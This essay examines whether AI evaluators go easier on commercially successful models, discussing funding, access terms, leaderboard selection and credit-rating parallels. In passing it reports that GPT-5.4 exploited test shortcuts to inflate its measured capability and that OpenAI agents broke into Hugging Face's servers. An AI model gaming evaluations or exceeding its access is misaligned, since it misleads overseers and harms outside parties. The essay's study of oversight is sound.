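# Do evaluators go easier on commercially successful AI models?

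## What leniency means and why counting reported flaws does not reveal it

AI evaluation means testing an artificial intelligence system to find out what it can do, how it fails and what harm it could cause. A red team attacks or misuses a system on purpose to find its flaws. A third-party auditor is an outside body that checks a company's product, or the company's claims about it, against a standard. Government institutes and independent researchers also test models. Here, "evaluator" means anyone, inside or outside the company, whose task is to find and report flaws in a product.

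Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI developers, are expanding their work with outside evaluators, as Huo reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), although people question the state of the science and the field's independence. California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). If evaluators are more lenient towards products that sell well, those audits will be weakest for the most widely used systems.

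### A milder verdict on the same evidence

Success-conditioned leniency means judging the same evidence more mildly because a product sells well or is widely used. The definition compares the verdict an evaluator gave with the verdict the same evaluator would have given on the same evidence if the product had failed commercially. Only the first verdict can be observed, so when a popular model passes its tests, the evaluators may have gone easy on it, or it may have deserved to pass. To tell which, a researcher needs a setting where the evidence stays fixed while success varies.

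In baseball, umpires' calls can be checked against camera data. When a batter does not swing, the umpire decides whether the pitch passed through the strike zone, an imaginary box over home plate. If it did, the pitch is a strike, which helps the pitcher; if not, it is a ball. By 2007 every major-league park had cameras that recorded where each pitch went. *Seeing Stars* (Kim and King, 2014) compared this data with the umpires' calls on 756,848 pitches, and measured each pitcher's status by how often he had made the All-Star Game, the yearly exhibition for the league's best players. For pitches outside the zone, the paper's model estimates a 12.8% chance of a wrongly called strike for a pitcher with no All-Star selections and 14.9% for a pitcher with five. For pitches inside the zone, the estimated chance of a wrongly called ball is 18.9% for the pitcher with no selections and 17.2% for the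 pitcher with five.

These gaps are small, but they appeared among professionals whose accuracy the league was monitoring. Kim and King also separate an advantage from a bias. If a famous scientist gets 100 citations for a discovery and an unknown one gets 10 for the same discovery, the famous scientist clearly has an advantage. Whether readers are biased in the famous scientist's favour or against the unknown one depends on how many citations the discovery deserved, which nobody knows. Cameras can establish the correct call for a pitch, but no instrument can establish how severe a flaw in an AI model is. The comparison is also limited because an All-Star record reflects fame rather than sales, and because an umpire decides in an instant, while an AI evaluator may have weeks.

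Another approach is to keep the product the same and change the name on it. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each write ten short blog posts. All three models then judged the 30 posts with no names attached, with the true names, and with two sets of false names. When Claude was the judge, its own posts won 60% of the votes under their true label and about 18% when labeled as Gemini's. Scores for specific qualities such as coherence changed much less, by at most 12 percentage points. This was a small study of 2025 models, but *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports a similar result for full-length research proposals. The label shifted the scores of identical proposals, and the real author made no significant difference.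 Both experiments show that a name alone can change a verdict, but neither varied how well a product sold.

A finding is what the evaluator observed, for instance that a chatbot gave usable instructions for a burglary in 7 of 100 attempts. A verdict is the evaluator's judgment of how serious the finding is. A decision is what somebody then does about it, such as delaying the release or shipping the model anyway. Leniency in the strict sense is a matter of the verdict, not the decision. A hospital that keeps a system after a harsh verdict, because switching would endanger patients, is weighing one harm against another and may be right to do so, but it is not being lenient in this sense.

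Verdicts are harder to compare when severity ratings count the number of people a flaw could reach. On such a scale, a flaw in a product with 100 million users should be rated worse than the same flaw in a product with a thousand, so even equal ratings would be a sign of leniency.

### Five steps from flaw to remedy

A flaw has to pass through several steps before anything changes. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar funnel for AI harms, in which someone must detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and disclose it, and a database must then include it. Five steps are enough to describe evaluators' work, and a model's commercial success can make each step more or less likely.

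1. Someone looks. A popular product has more users to stumble on its faults, and researchers have more reason to spend time on it. On the other hand, people may assume that with so many users somebody must have checked already.
2. They find the flaw. Revenue pays for better testing, and companies that invest more in detection surface more violations, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out. Revenue also pays for repairs, so the flaws that remain may be the hard ones to find.
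3. They rate its severity. Fees or admiration could pull the rating down. The product's reach could push it up, and so could the wish to make a name by exposing a famous system.
4. They report it. A large vendor may run a good reporting channel, or it may tie testers to secrecy. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that 3 let the reporter stay anonymous and 9 allowed public disclosure. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know which channels existed.
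5. Someone acts. Publicity and lawsuits press a successful company to fix things, while the cost of withdrawing the product grows with every customer.

Outsiders usually see only the results of the fourth step, and companies disclose little more. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched public records of AI incidents to US securities filings and found that the companies involved reported fewer than 2% of incidents themselves.

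### Two products with 100 flaws each

Suppose that two products have 100 flaws each, equally serious. One is popular and the other obscure. Suppose also that evaluators report every flaw they judge serious and drop the rest, so that the share they report measures how strict they are. The number of published flaws is then

flaws that exist × share found × share of those reported.

Many people examine the popular product and find 60 of its 100 flaws, but they report only half of those, or 30. The few people who examine the obscure product find 20 of its 100 flaws and report 90% of those, or 18.

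| Case | Flaws that exist | Found | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular product, lenient evaluators | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| Obscure product, stricter evaluators | 100 | 20 | 18 |
| Popular but better product, strict evaluators | 50 | 30 | 30 |

The popular product's evaluators left out half of the flaws they knew about, while the obscure product's evaluators left out one in ten. The popular product still has more published flaws, so the last column alone makes it look more harshly treated. Even if its evaluators had left out 70%, they would have published 18 flaws, the same number as for the obscure product. The bottom row shows a second problem. A product with half as many flaws as the popular one, examined just as thoroughly by evaluators who report everything they find, also ends up with 30 published flaws. Readers therefore can't tell from the count alone whether evaluators were lenient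 with a flawed product or strict with a better one.

Comparing the share of findings that evaluators report would be better than comparing counts, but evaluators rarely publish the list of what they dropped. The comparison also depends heavily on the assumption that the flaws are equally serious, and people who search harder may turn up more trivial ones. A similar problem arises with blood clots in patients with severe brain injuries. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury* reports that doctors found clots in 5.5% of patients when they tested only on clinical grounds, 15.1% when they scanned everyone on the seventh day, and 20.7% when they scanned twice a week. These were different groups of patients, so screening may not explain the whole difference. But routine scanning has not brought a matching fall in clots that reach the lungs, and it remains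 uncertain how much the extra clots matter. Similarly, the evaluators of a heavily examined AI model might dismiss a larger share of their findings and be right to do so.

### The rival explanations

Any study that claims to have found leniency has to rule out two other explanations. One is that successful products are better. People tend to buy what works, and sales pay for testing and repairs, so a favorable evaluation may be accurate rather than lenient. The other is the exposure effect, in which more flaws come to light in a product because more people use and examine it. Exposure tends to hide leniency because it adds to the number of published flaws even when evaluators are going easy on the product.

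The exposure effect is better documented, mostly in ordinary software. *The Popularity Hypothesis in Software Security* (Ruohonen and Ramadan, 2025) examined 381,993 packages of reusable code written in PHP, a programming language common on websites. Only 777 of them, about 0.2%, had ever had a reported vulnerability, and these were more popular on average. Probably nobody has looked hard at most of the other 381,216, so the lack of reports is little evidence that they are secure. But all the measures of popularity, together with the number of releases, explained only about 5% of the variation in reported vulnerabilities, and an earlier study of Java packages had concluded that popularity was not a reliable indicator of security.

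Counting reported flaws can make careful developers look worse. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2022) found more reported vulnerabilities in packages that showed more signs of good security practice. The paper suggests this is because more clients use these packages, so more people test and attack them, but the study did not control for popularity and could not confirm this.

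*Deriving a Usage-Independent Software Quality Metric* (2020) cites a finding that defects rise by a factor of two to three for a tenfold rise in users, for software of similar complexity. The threefold gap in discovery between the two imaginary products is at the top of that range. Another study cited in the paper found about 1.25 times as many change requests for each doubling of users, or roughly 2.1 times as many for a tenfold rise. But in the paper's own data on mobile apps, crashes and similar errors rose by a factor of 1.02 to 1.04 per doubling on Android and 1.6 on iOS. These numbers don't provide a single correction factor that could be applied to AI models.

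Mengesha and colleagues give an example from AI of how far a count can mislead. They asked how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm when US users sought support on the subject. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports, rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. The researchers estimate that the bad conversations themselves rose much less steeply, from 2.4 million to 4 million, while all conversations on the subject rose from 4 million to 12 million. The share that went badly therefore fell from 60% to about a third, so the average conversation was safer even though more people were coming to harm.

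Those estimates are rough. They apply OpenAI's own figures for good and bad responses to every chatbot, and once the researchers allowed for uncertainty, their method gave a weight of only 58.6% to the conclusion that use was growing while harm per use fell. But the warning about counts does not depend on the exact numbers. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) says that incident data in general typically reflect reporting practices more than actual events. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events* acknowledges that the US database of drug side effects also lacks a reliable count of users.

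### Which success, and how it could reach the evaluator

"Success" can mean revenue, number of users, market share, fame, or value as a client, and studies use whichever they can measure. These measures can disagree. According to figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected, ChatGPT grew from about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, while OpenAI's share of chatbot users fell from around 80% to around 60%. In the label experiment by Saraf and colleagues, the name that raised scores was Claude, even though ChatGPT had most of the users. Ruohonen and Ramadan found something similar within a single dataset. Packages with vulnerabilities had more installs on average, but after controlling for the other measures of popularity, more installs went with slightly fewer reported vulnerabilities.

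Value as a client is probably the easiest of these kinds of success to overlook. A small company that provides a third of an auditor's income may matter more to that auditor than a very large company that pays it nothing. In credit ratings, where the company being rated usually pays, this kind of success is the most likely to influence the rating. A finding about the effect of fame is therefore weak evidence about the effect of fees, and vice versa.

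Success could reach an evaluator's judgement, or the public's view of it, through four channels:

- Money and access: an evaluator may go easy on a company to keep its fees, its invitations or the prospect of a job, like the invented evaluator in Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), who fears that anything short of a glowing report will cost him both the job and the next evaluation.
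- Success taken as evidence: an evaluator may reason that a product with so many satisfied customers cannot be very dangerous, and give it the benefit of the doubt.
- Dependence on the product: once evaluators, or the institutions they answer to, rely on a system for their own work, a failing verdict would hurt them as well.
- Control over what is published: a company with enough leverage may keep a harsh verdict from the public, which is one reason why the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, demands full editorial control for evaluators who work inside AI companies.

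## Who tests AI models, who pays them and what they have published

When a company releases a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, it usually publishes a system card, which reports how the company and others tested the model. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The other 166 or so, roughly two per system card, came from other organisations.

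There are few outside evaluators, and the same ones work with several developers. Some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. The same small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders supports several evaluators, and the funding is significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance.

The paper calls its map preliminary. The map can only show what evaluators and funders disclose, so it misses any test that a developer left out of its system card. The 68% is a share of evaluations cited, which may differ a lot from the share of work done, since a quick benchmark counts the same as a three-week red-team exercise. The map covers who tested and who paid but not how severe the verdicts were, so it can locate conflicts of interest but can't show whether they changed a verdict.

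Donors can also introduce bias. The research group Epoch AI lists the larger gifts it receives on its *Funders* page, which shows $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone. People who give because they worry about AI may be more interested in alarming results than in dull ones. If that influences evaluators at all, it would make them harsher on models, the opposite of the effect of a developer's fees.

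### Company teams

A company's own testers depend on it for their pay and their access to the model, and it decides what goes into the system card. They also know the system better than anyone else, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents leading AI developers.

A serious finding by a company's own safety team can delay a release that the rest of the company is waiting for. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early so that a product can meet its deadline. A tester who resists may lose influence or, at worst, their job.

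In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Goswami and colleagues (2025) interviewed developers and compared 186 reports that developers published when they released models with 248 outside sources. They looked at bias, fairness, privacy, environmental costs and labour practices. The developers' reporting on these subjects was sparse and often superficial, and in areas such as environmental impact it was declining. The gaps could mean that companies hide bad results or that they never ran the tests.

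Outsiders may not get to check the internal work either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's safety framework a score of 25% for its commitments on having third parties replicate evaluations. In the framework, OpenAI promised outside testing only if it judged that a deployment warranted it, and then only "when available and feasible".

### Outside evaluators and their money

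Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deception by AI models, generally charges a market rate. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay, at least until the field finds a better arrangement. Apollo refuses payment that depends on the outcome, as well as separate grants and investments from organisations it evaluates. It also doesn't let staff evaluate companies in which they have a financial interest. These precautions are sensible, but they cover only the current contract and individual employees, so Apollo as an organisation still has a reason to want the next contract.

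METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, takes no money from AI companies. Most of its funding comes from donations, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. But it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models, for its evaluations, research and engineering. AVERI, the auditing organisation where Brundage works, has a similar policy. According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI took no compensation for its audit of Google DeepMind and refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. It accepts credits for using six companies' models, including Google DeepMind's.

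Free use of a model is worth money to an evaluator, because testing agents takes a lot of use. Brundage and colleagues note that outside assessors generally have a fraction of the computing budget, staff and specialised tools that developers have. An evaluator that takes no fees could still lose free use and early access. How much that would matter depends on what it could still do with the public product and its own funds. METR seems better placed than most to manage without them, since its *Updates* reports commitments of around $71 million over the six months to August 2026.

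Taxpayers fund the government institutes. Brundage and colleagues say that the UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and that its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has substantially fewer resources. Developers have let both institutes test models before release, and the institutes found safety problems that the developers then fixed. The institutes receive no fees, so a harsh report would not reduce their income. But companies take part voluntarily, so an institute could lose early access to the next model. Governments publish little about their assessments, although the UK institute publishes more than most.

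These categories overlap. The UK institute helps fund METR, which also earns a small part of its income from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office. Founders Pledge, a grant-making charity, gave Apart Research $200,000 for manipulation evaluations meant for the same office. A regulator's evidence can therefore come from a nonprofit that is funded by a donor and tests models supplied by a developer.

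Academics mostly test products that anybody can use. This gives them more freedom to publish, but it also means they see only what an ordinary customer sees. Some security tests break a product's terms of use, so Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for researchers who run such tests in good faith.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) judges a team's independence by whether it can publish freely, choose its targets, design its methods, repeat its work and keep going without a provider's approval or goodwill. It rates ten African evaluation projects on four levels. A team that controls its design and publication but relies on infrastructure that somebody else can withdraw reaches only the third level, "partial". Many well-funded evaluators in rich countries would probably get the same rating, since the model they test belongs to the company they are judging.

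| Evaluator | Who pays | Who grants access | Who can hold back results | What a harsh report could cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company teams | The developer | The developer | The developer | Influence or a job |
| Contracted evaluators | The developer | The developer | Depends on the contract, which is usually confidential | The next contract |
| Donation-funded evaluators | Mostly donors | The developer, often with free use of its models | Depends on the agreement | Early access and free use |
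| Government institutes | Taxpayers | The developer, mostly voluntarily | The government, under terms that are seldom public | Early access |
| Academics | Universities and grant-makers | Nobody, if the product is public | Usually nobody outside the team | An account, if the test breaks the terms of use |
| Public leaderboards | Varies | The developer, for unreleased models | The operator, whose rules may let developers keep scores private | Early models to rank |

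### Who sets the terms

Brundage and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that developers control most of the conditions under which others test their models. Most evaluators get black-box access, which means they can send inputs to a model and read its outputs. They rarely, if ever, see the training data or the model's internals. They usually have no more than a few weeks, and often only days. Companies negotiate each contract separately and in confidence, so outsiders seldom learn what the evaluator could examine or publish. Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors.

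The authors conclude from this that assessors "may face implicit pressure" to avoid findings that could endanger their access to future models, which depends on good relations with developers. They also suggest that media backlash after safety incidents could lead assessors to soften critical conclusions. Both statements are about incentives, and neither includes an example of an evaluator who gave in. Many of the authors work for AVERI, METR, Apollo and other organisations that would get more work if companies adopted the paper's proposals. But they also have direct experience with the contracts, and they say they rely on it where published sources are lacking.

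Developers describe much the same arrangements and defend them. The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but cannot replace it, and that developers bring in outsiders "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". It gives practical reasons for leaving that choice to developers. Few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and assessors' methods differ so much that their results are hard to compare. A full replication takes a lot of time and computing power, and might require a company to share trade secrets. These difficulties are real and would justify limiting the number of tests, but they are a weaker argument for letting the company choose which tests are run.

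OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) is mostly about whether outside results are valid. It focuses on the "harness", the software around a model that gives it tools, tracks its progress and lets it recover from mistakes. A poor harness or a small token budget can make a capable model look incapable (tokens are the small units of text that a model processes). In one test by the UK institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and it was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI therefore asks outsiders who measure its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline with Codex, its own coding agent.

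An evaluator with little money and only a few days may find a model less capable, and therefore less dangerous, than it is, without intending to be lenient. If the developer set the budget and deadline, that result favours the developer even when the evaluator is honest.

Evaluators also have to make judgement calls that can change a result a great deal. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. Its first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR discounted them. The same test runs therefore gave two very different estimates, depending on which successes people decided to count. There is no reason to think that METR was going easy on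 OpenAI, which cites the correction as good practice.

METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. In that post, METR asks readers not to call the work an audit. By early 2026 METR had obtained much better terms for a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The four companies shared their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and could not veto the public report.

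Before approving the release of its non-public information, any company could leave the pilot without the public learning of it. Each company could also remove or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned these redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. The companies saw a draft a week before the planned publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

METR says that it depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced the design of the pilot and smaller decisions, such as which redactions it contested. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

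A careful evaluator should leave out claims that it can't defend. Doing so would be lenient only if METR held flattering claims to a lower standard, or would have kept the same unflattering claim about a company whose goodwill it didn't need. We can't tell from METR's account whether either is true. METR stands by its conclusions, and an evaluator that wanted to hide favouritism would be unlikely to publish this list. Still, the list is the clearest statement from an AI evaluator that its relationships with companies affect what it publishes.

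In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let outsiders investigate, but on even tighter terms than before. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, according to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reproduced by beSpacific. OpenAI could redact the report, although METR wrote that nothing important to the conclusions had been removed apart from what the text noted. One commenter on the report praised the investigators but called the terms extremely restrictive and objected to OpenAI taking credit for an independent inquiry.

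Evaluators may also have to keep what they learn confidential. Under the policy in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), staff may comment on a company only using public information and should avoid blanket statements about it. The people who know most about a developer's weaknesses may therefore say very little about them in public, so their silence is poor evidence that they approve.

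*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reported in September 2026 that most outside evaluators had still not had access to developers' live internal systems. But testing is becoming less voluntary. Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance with the law every year, though the developers still hire the auditor.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

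Public leaderboards rank models by score. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. A statistical method called Bradley–Terry turns these votes into scores, and the gap between two models' scores predicts how often one will beat the other. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined a policy that let a small group of preferred providers test several versions of a model privately and submit only the score of the version they liked best. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period studied. In the paper's simulations, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered several private variants on the real leaderboard and found that even a few produced large gains.

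The gain comes from picking the highest-scoring variant. Suppose a developer builds ten variants whose measured scores are normally distributed around 1,300 with a standard deviation of 65 points. The best of the ten will score about 1,400 on average, because the highest of ten such draws averages about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Some of this advantage may be genuine, since one variant can be better than the others, and users will benefit if the company releases it. The rest is luck in the voting. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that submitting several entries could bring an advantage even when the underlying models were identical, in which case the advantage is entirely luck.

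The rules favoured some companies by letting them discard poor results while others had to keep theirs. This could happen even if every vote was fair, and the voters did not know whose answers they were reading. Of the five steps from flaw to remedy, the favouritism occurred at the reporting stage.

The advantage also did not simply follow popularity. The paper names Meta, Google and Amazon, all very large companies, among the main beneficiaries, but not OpenAI, whose ChatGPT had most of the chatbot users. A company's size, willingness to submit many variants or good relations with the operator might explain the pattern just as well as the sales of a particular model. The paper is good evidence that an evaluator treated providers unequally, but weaker evidence that it favored commercially successful models.

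### Dismissals, critical reports and useful alarm

The most serious recent dispute over in-house model testers is at OpenAI. On October 9, 2026, the company said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but it gave no further details (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

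The three people OpenAI fired give a different account. Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to look into the Hugging Face incident, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. In a letter, the three wrote that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The three also wrote in the letter that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals may have discouraged open disagreement about safety.

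The public evidence does not show which account is true. If the researchers did mishandle sensitive information, OpenAI had a legitimate reason to act. Either way, their colleagues could become more guarded with outside evaluators, because they too must guess what they are allowed to share. METR can only assess what people at the company show it, so with less evidence it could write a milder report even if its standards did not change.

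METR nevertheless published a review on October 22 that found weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. It had published a critical review of Anthropic's monitoring in March. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the most commercially successful developers, and METR depends on both for access, so these reviews count against the idea that evaluators won't publicly criticize successful companies. METR may still have been more lenient than it would have been with a company it didn't depend on.

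A report that sounds harsh can still help the company. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers have used somewhat frightening capability results to their own advantage, by choosing which evaluators get access and which results to feature in system cards. Customers can take a finding that a model is alarmingly good at hacking as a sign that it is powerful, whereas a finding that the company's own safeguards failed is much harder to advertise. A measure of severity would have to separate these two kinds of finding, because otherwise an evaluator could look strict while producing good publicity.

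### No direct comparison by sales or users

No published study appears to compare how severely evaluators judge AI models with different revenues or numbers of users, so there is no direct evidence on whether evaluators go easier on commercially successful models.

In the closest work, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, four types of funder and 51 groups of consumers. Language models made some of the institutions' decisions. The main experiment tested whether a benchmark's questions and weighting should be public or secret. Secrecy brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but further from it on a few. The researchers present the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses and note that experimental data on such questions are not always available.

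METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them, all about models from OpenAI or Anthropic. It did the other 3, all about the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, without company involvement. If the verdicts in the two groups differed, the reason might be the companies' sales, METR's access, the models' abilities or the safeguards around them. Fifteen reports are far too few to separate these explanations.

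Evaluators' verdicts are also hard to compare. Brundage and colleagues observe that evaluators use different threat models and scoring, and that the criteria for passing or failing are often implicit. Because only a handful of organisations specialise in testing AI models, a researcher could not easily find many that had judged the same model under different financial arrangements.

Evaluators' conflicts of interest are well documented and are a reason to expect pressure, but they don't show whether evaluators are more lenient, because people respond to pressure in different ways. An evaluator that gives in may lose the reputation on which its donations or future contracts depend. Another may overcompensate and be harsher with a company that pays it, to avoid accusations of favouritism.

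Proof that evaluators were lenient would not show that they were *more* lenient with successful products. Suppose an evaluator rates the severity of every client's flaws one step too low because any client could withdraw its access. Its reports would be equally mild for the market leader and for a start-up with no customers. Success would matter only if it increased the pressure on evaluators. That could happen if a successful developer pays larger fees, offers more free use or has a model that an evaluator particularly needs to see. All of this is plausible in AI, but nobody seems to have measured it.

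## When the company being judged pays the judge: credit ratings

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay its debt. The scale runs from AAA, the safest grade, through AA, A and BBB to the grades investors call junk. Most grades come in three steps, such as A+, A and A-, and each step is called a notch. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, do about 95% of the business.

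Economists have studied leniency more closely in credit ratings than anywhere else, mainly because the data are good. The agencies have rated thousands of similar products on much the same scale, two or three agencies often rate the same bond, and researchers can check the ratings years later against whether the borrower repaid or defaulted.

### How borrowers came to pay for their own grades

John Moody began grading railroad bonds in 1909 and sold the ratings to investors in books. In the early 1970s, rating agencies switched to charging the companies that issued the debt, an arrangement called issuer-pays. Jeon and Lovo (2013), in *Credit Rating Industry*, attribute the switch partly to fast photocopiers, which let investors read the ratings without subscribing.

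Rating a new long-term corporate bond typically costs 0.04% to 0.05% of the amount borrowed, or $80,000 to $100,000 on a $200 million bond. The issuer pays one fee for the assessment and a second if it wants the rating published. An issuer that dislikes the grade it is about to get can therefore drop the agency and try another, a practice known as ratings shopping.

The conflict is sharpest in structured debt. A bank pools many mortgages or other loans and sells the right to the repayments in slices, called tranches. Losses hit the lowest tranche first, so the top tranche can earn an AAA grade even when many of the loans are risky. Suppose a bank sells a $100 million pool as an AAA tranche of $80 million and two lower tranches of $10 million each. The AAA tranche loses nothing unless losses on the pool exceed $20 million. If a lenient agency allows an AAA tranche of $85 million, the bank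 can sell more of the pool at the low interest rate that AAA debt pays, but investors in that tranche are protected from only the first $15 million of losses. According to Jeon and Lovo, roughly 60% of structured products had AAA ratings, against fewer than 1% of corporate bonds.

*Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2011) reports that the ten largest issuers accounted for 55% to 68% of new mortgage-backed securities in each year from 2000 to 2006. At the peak of the market, structured finance brought in 44% of Moody's revenue. A bank that sells dozens of deals a year can take much more work to another agency than a company that borrows occasionally. US regulators later found a message in which a senior manager at a rating agency wrote that one team had disagreed with a colleague "because they believed it would negatively impact business".

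### When a favour pays

An agency that cares only about its income will inflate a disputed rating when

future fees at risk > chance of exposure × value of the reputation lost.

In a hypothetical example, a small client issues one $200 million bond a year and a large client issues ten. At a fee of 4.5 basis points, the agency earns $90,000 per bond. Over five years, it earns $450,000 from the small client and $4.5 million from the large one. In this example, either client would leave after a harsh rating, and an agency caught inflating a rating would lose $50 million of other business.

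If the chance of exposure is 2%, a favour has an expected cost of $1 million, so the agency will do it for the large client but not for the small one. The agency profits from favouring the large client whenever the chance of exposure is below 9%, and from favouring the small client only when it is below 0.9%. Between those two values, only the large client gets a better rating than it deserves. Below 0.9% both do, so a researcher who compared the two clients would find no difference between them, even though the ratings would be least accurate then. Most of the studies below compare clients with each other, so they can detect favouritism but not leniency towards everyone.

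A large client has power over the agency because it can punish one harsh rating by withdrawing all its other work. If it wanted a favour on every bond, the agency would risk exposure fifty times, and the client would lose much of that advantage. A scandal over a famous company's debt might also do more damage than one over an obscure company's. The inequality therefore implies that larger clients get more leniency only when the fees at risk grow faster with the client's size than the expected damage does.

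The agencies' main defence is that they depend on their reputation, so no single client could be worth a false rating. S&P told US regulators in 2002 that its ratings business was "wholly dependent on continued market confidence". Cole and Cooley largely agree in *Rating Agencies*. In their model, reputation keeps ratings sound even when issuers pay, although issuers can still bias the published ratings by hiding those they don't like. They blame regulators' reliance on ratings more than the fees, and call much of the concern about who pays "a distraction".

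In other models, reputation restrains agencies less. In *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009), the agency gets an imperfect signal of whether an investment is good or bad and offers the issuer a report, which the issuer can buy or refuse. Some investors take ratings at face value, while others work out what the agency stands to gain. When more investors are trusting, a good report is worth more to the issuer, so the agency can earn more by writing one. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro argue that booms strengthen this incentive, because more investors are trusting and an agency that understates risk is less likely to get caught. Competition doesn't necessarily help, because with two agencies the issuer has two chances of a favourable report and can choose to publish only the better one.

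The mix of an agency's income matters too. In the model in *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009), reputation restrains an agency only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. When complex products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it inflates ratings every time. An agency can build trust with years of accurate ratings and then use that trust to profit from inflated ones. A more trusted agency can earn more this way.

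Cole and Cooley's argument and these two models have different conclusions because they rest on different assumptions about investors and what the agency has to lose. Theory alone can't show which assumptions are realistic, so the question is whether important clients actually got better ratings than they deserved.

### Better ratings for the clients who bring more work

Banks often give some rating agencies more business than others. From 1999 to 2011, S&P rated $157 billion of Bank of America's structured debt and Fitch $89 billion. Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, used such differences to test whether agencies give better ratings to issuers that bring them more business. Their main sample had 672 deals, mostly European, and 1,404 pairs of a deal and an agency that rated it.

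The study converted each tranche's grade into the extra interest that debt with that grade usually paid, then averaged these figures across the deal. A lower number means a better rating, and the average was 10 basis points. The study measured shared business as the value of the issuer's structured debt that the agency rated in the six months before and after the deal. It compared each issuer with itself, so an issuer's lasting reputation or skill could not produce the result. It also controlled for the type of loan, the country, the date, guarantees and reserves, and how many of the underlying loans were at least 90 days behind on payments about nine months later.

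An increase of one standard deviation in shared business (about four times as much business) was associated with a deal rating that was better by 41% of the average, or 4 basis points. The 41% comes from an approximation that is accurate only for small changes. An exact calculation from the same coefficient gives an improvement of about a third, which is still large.

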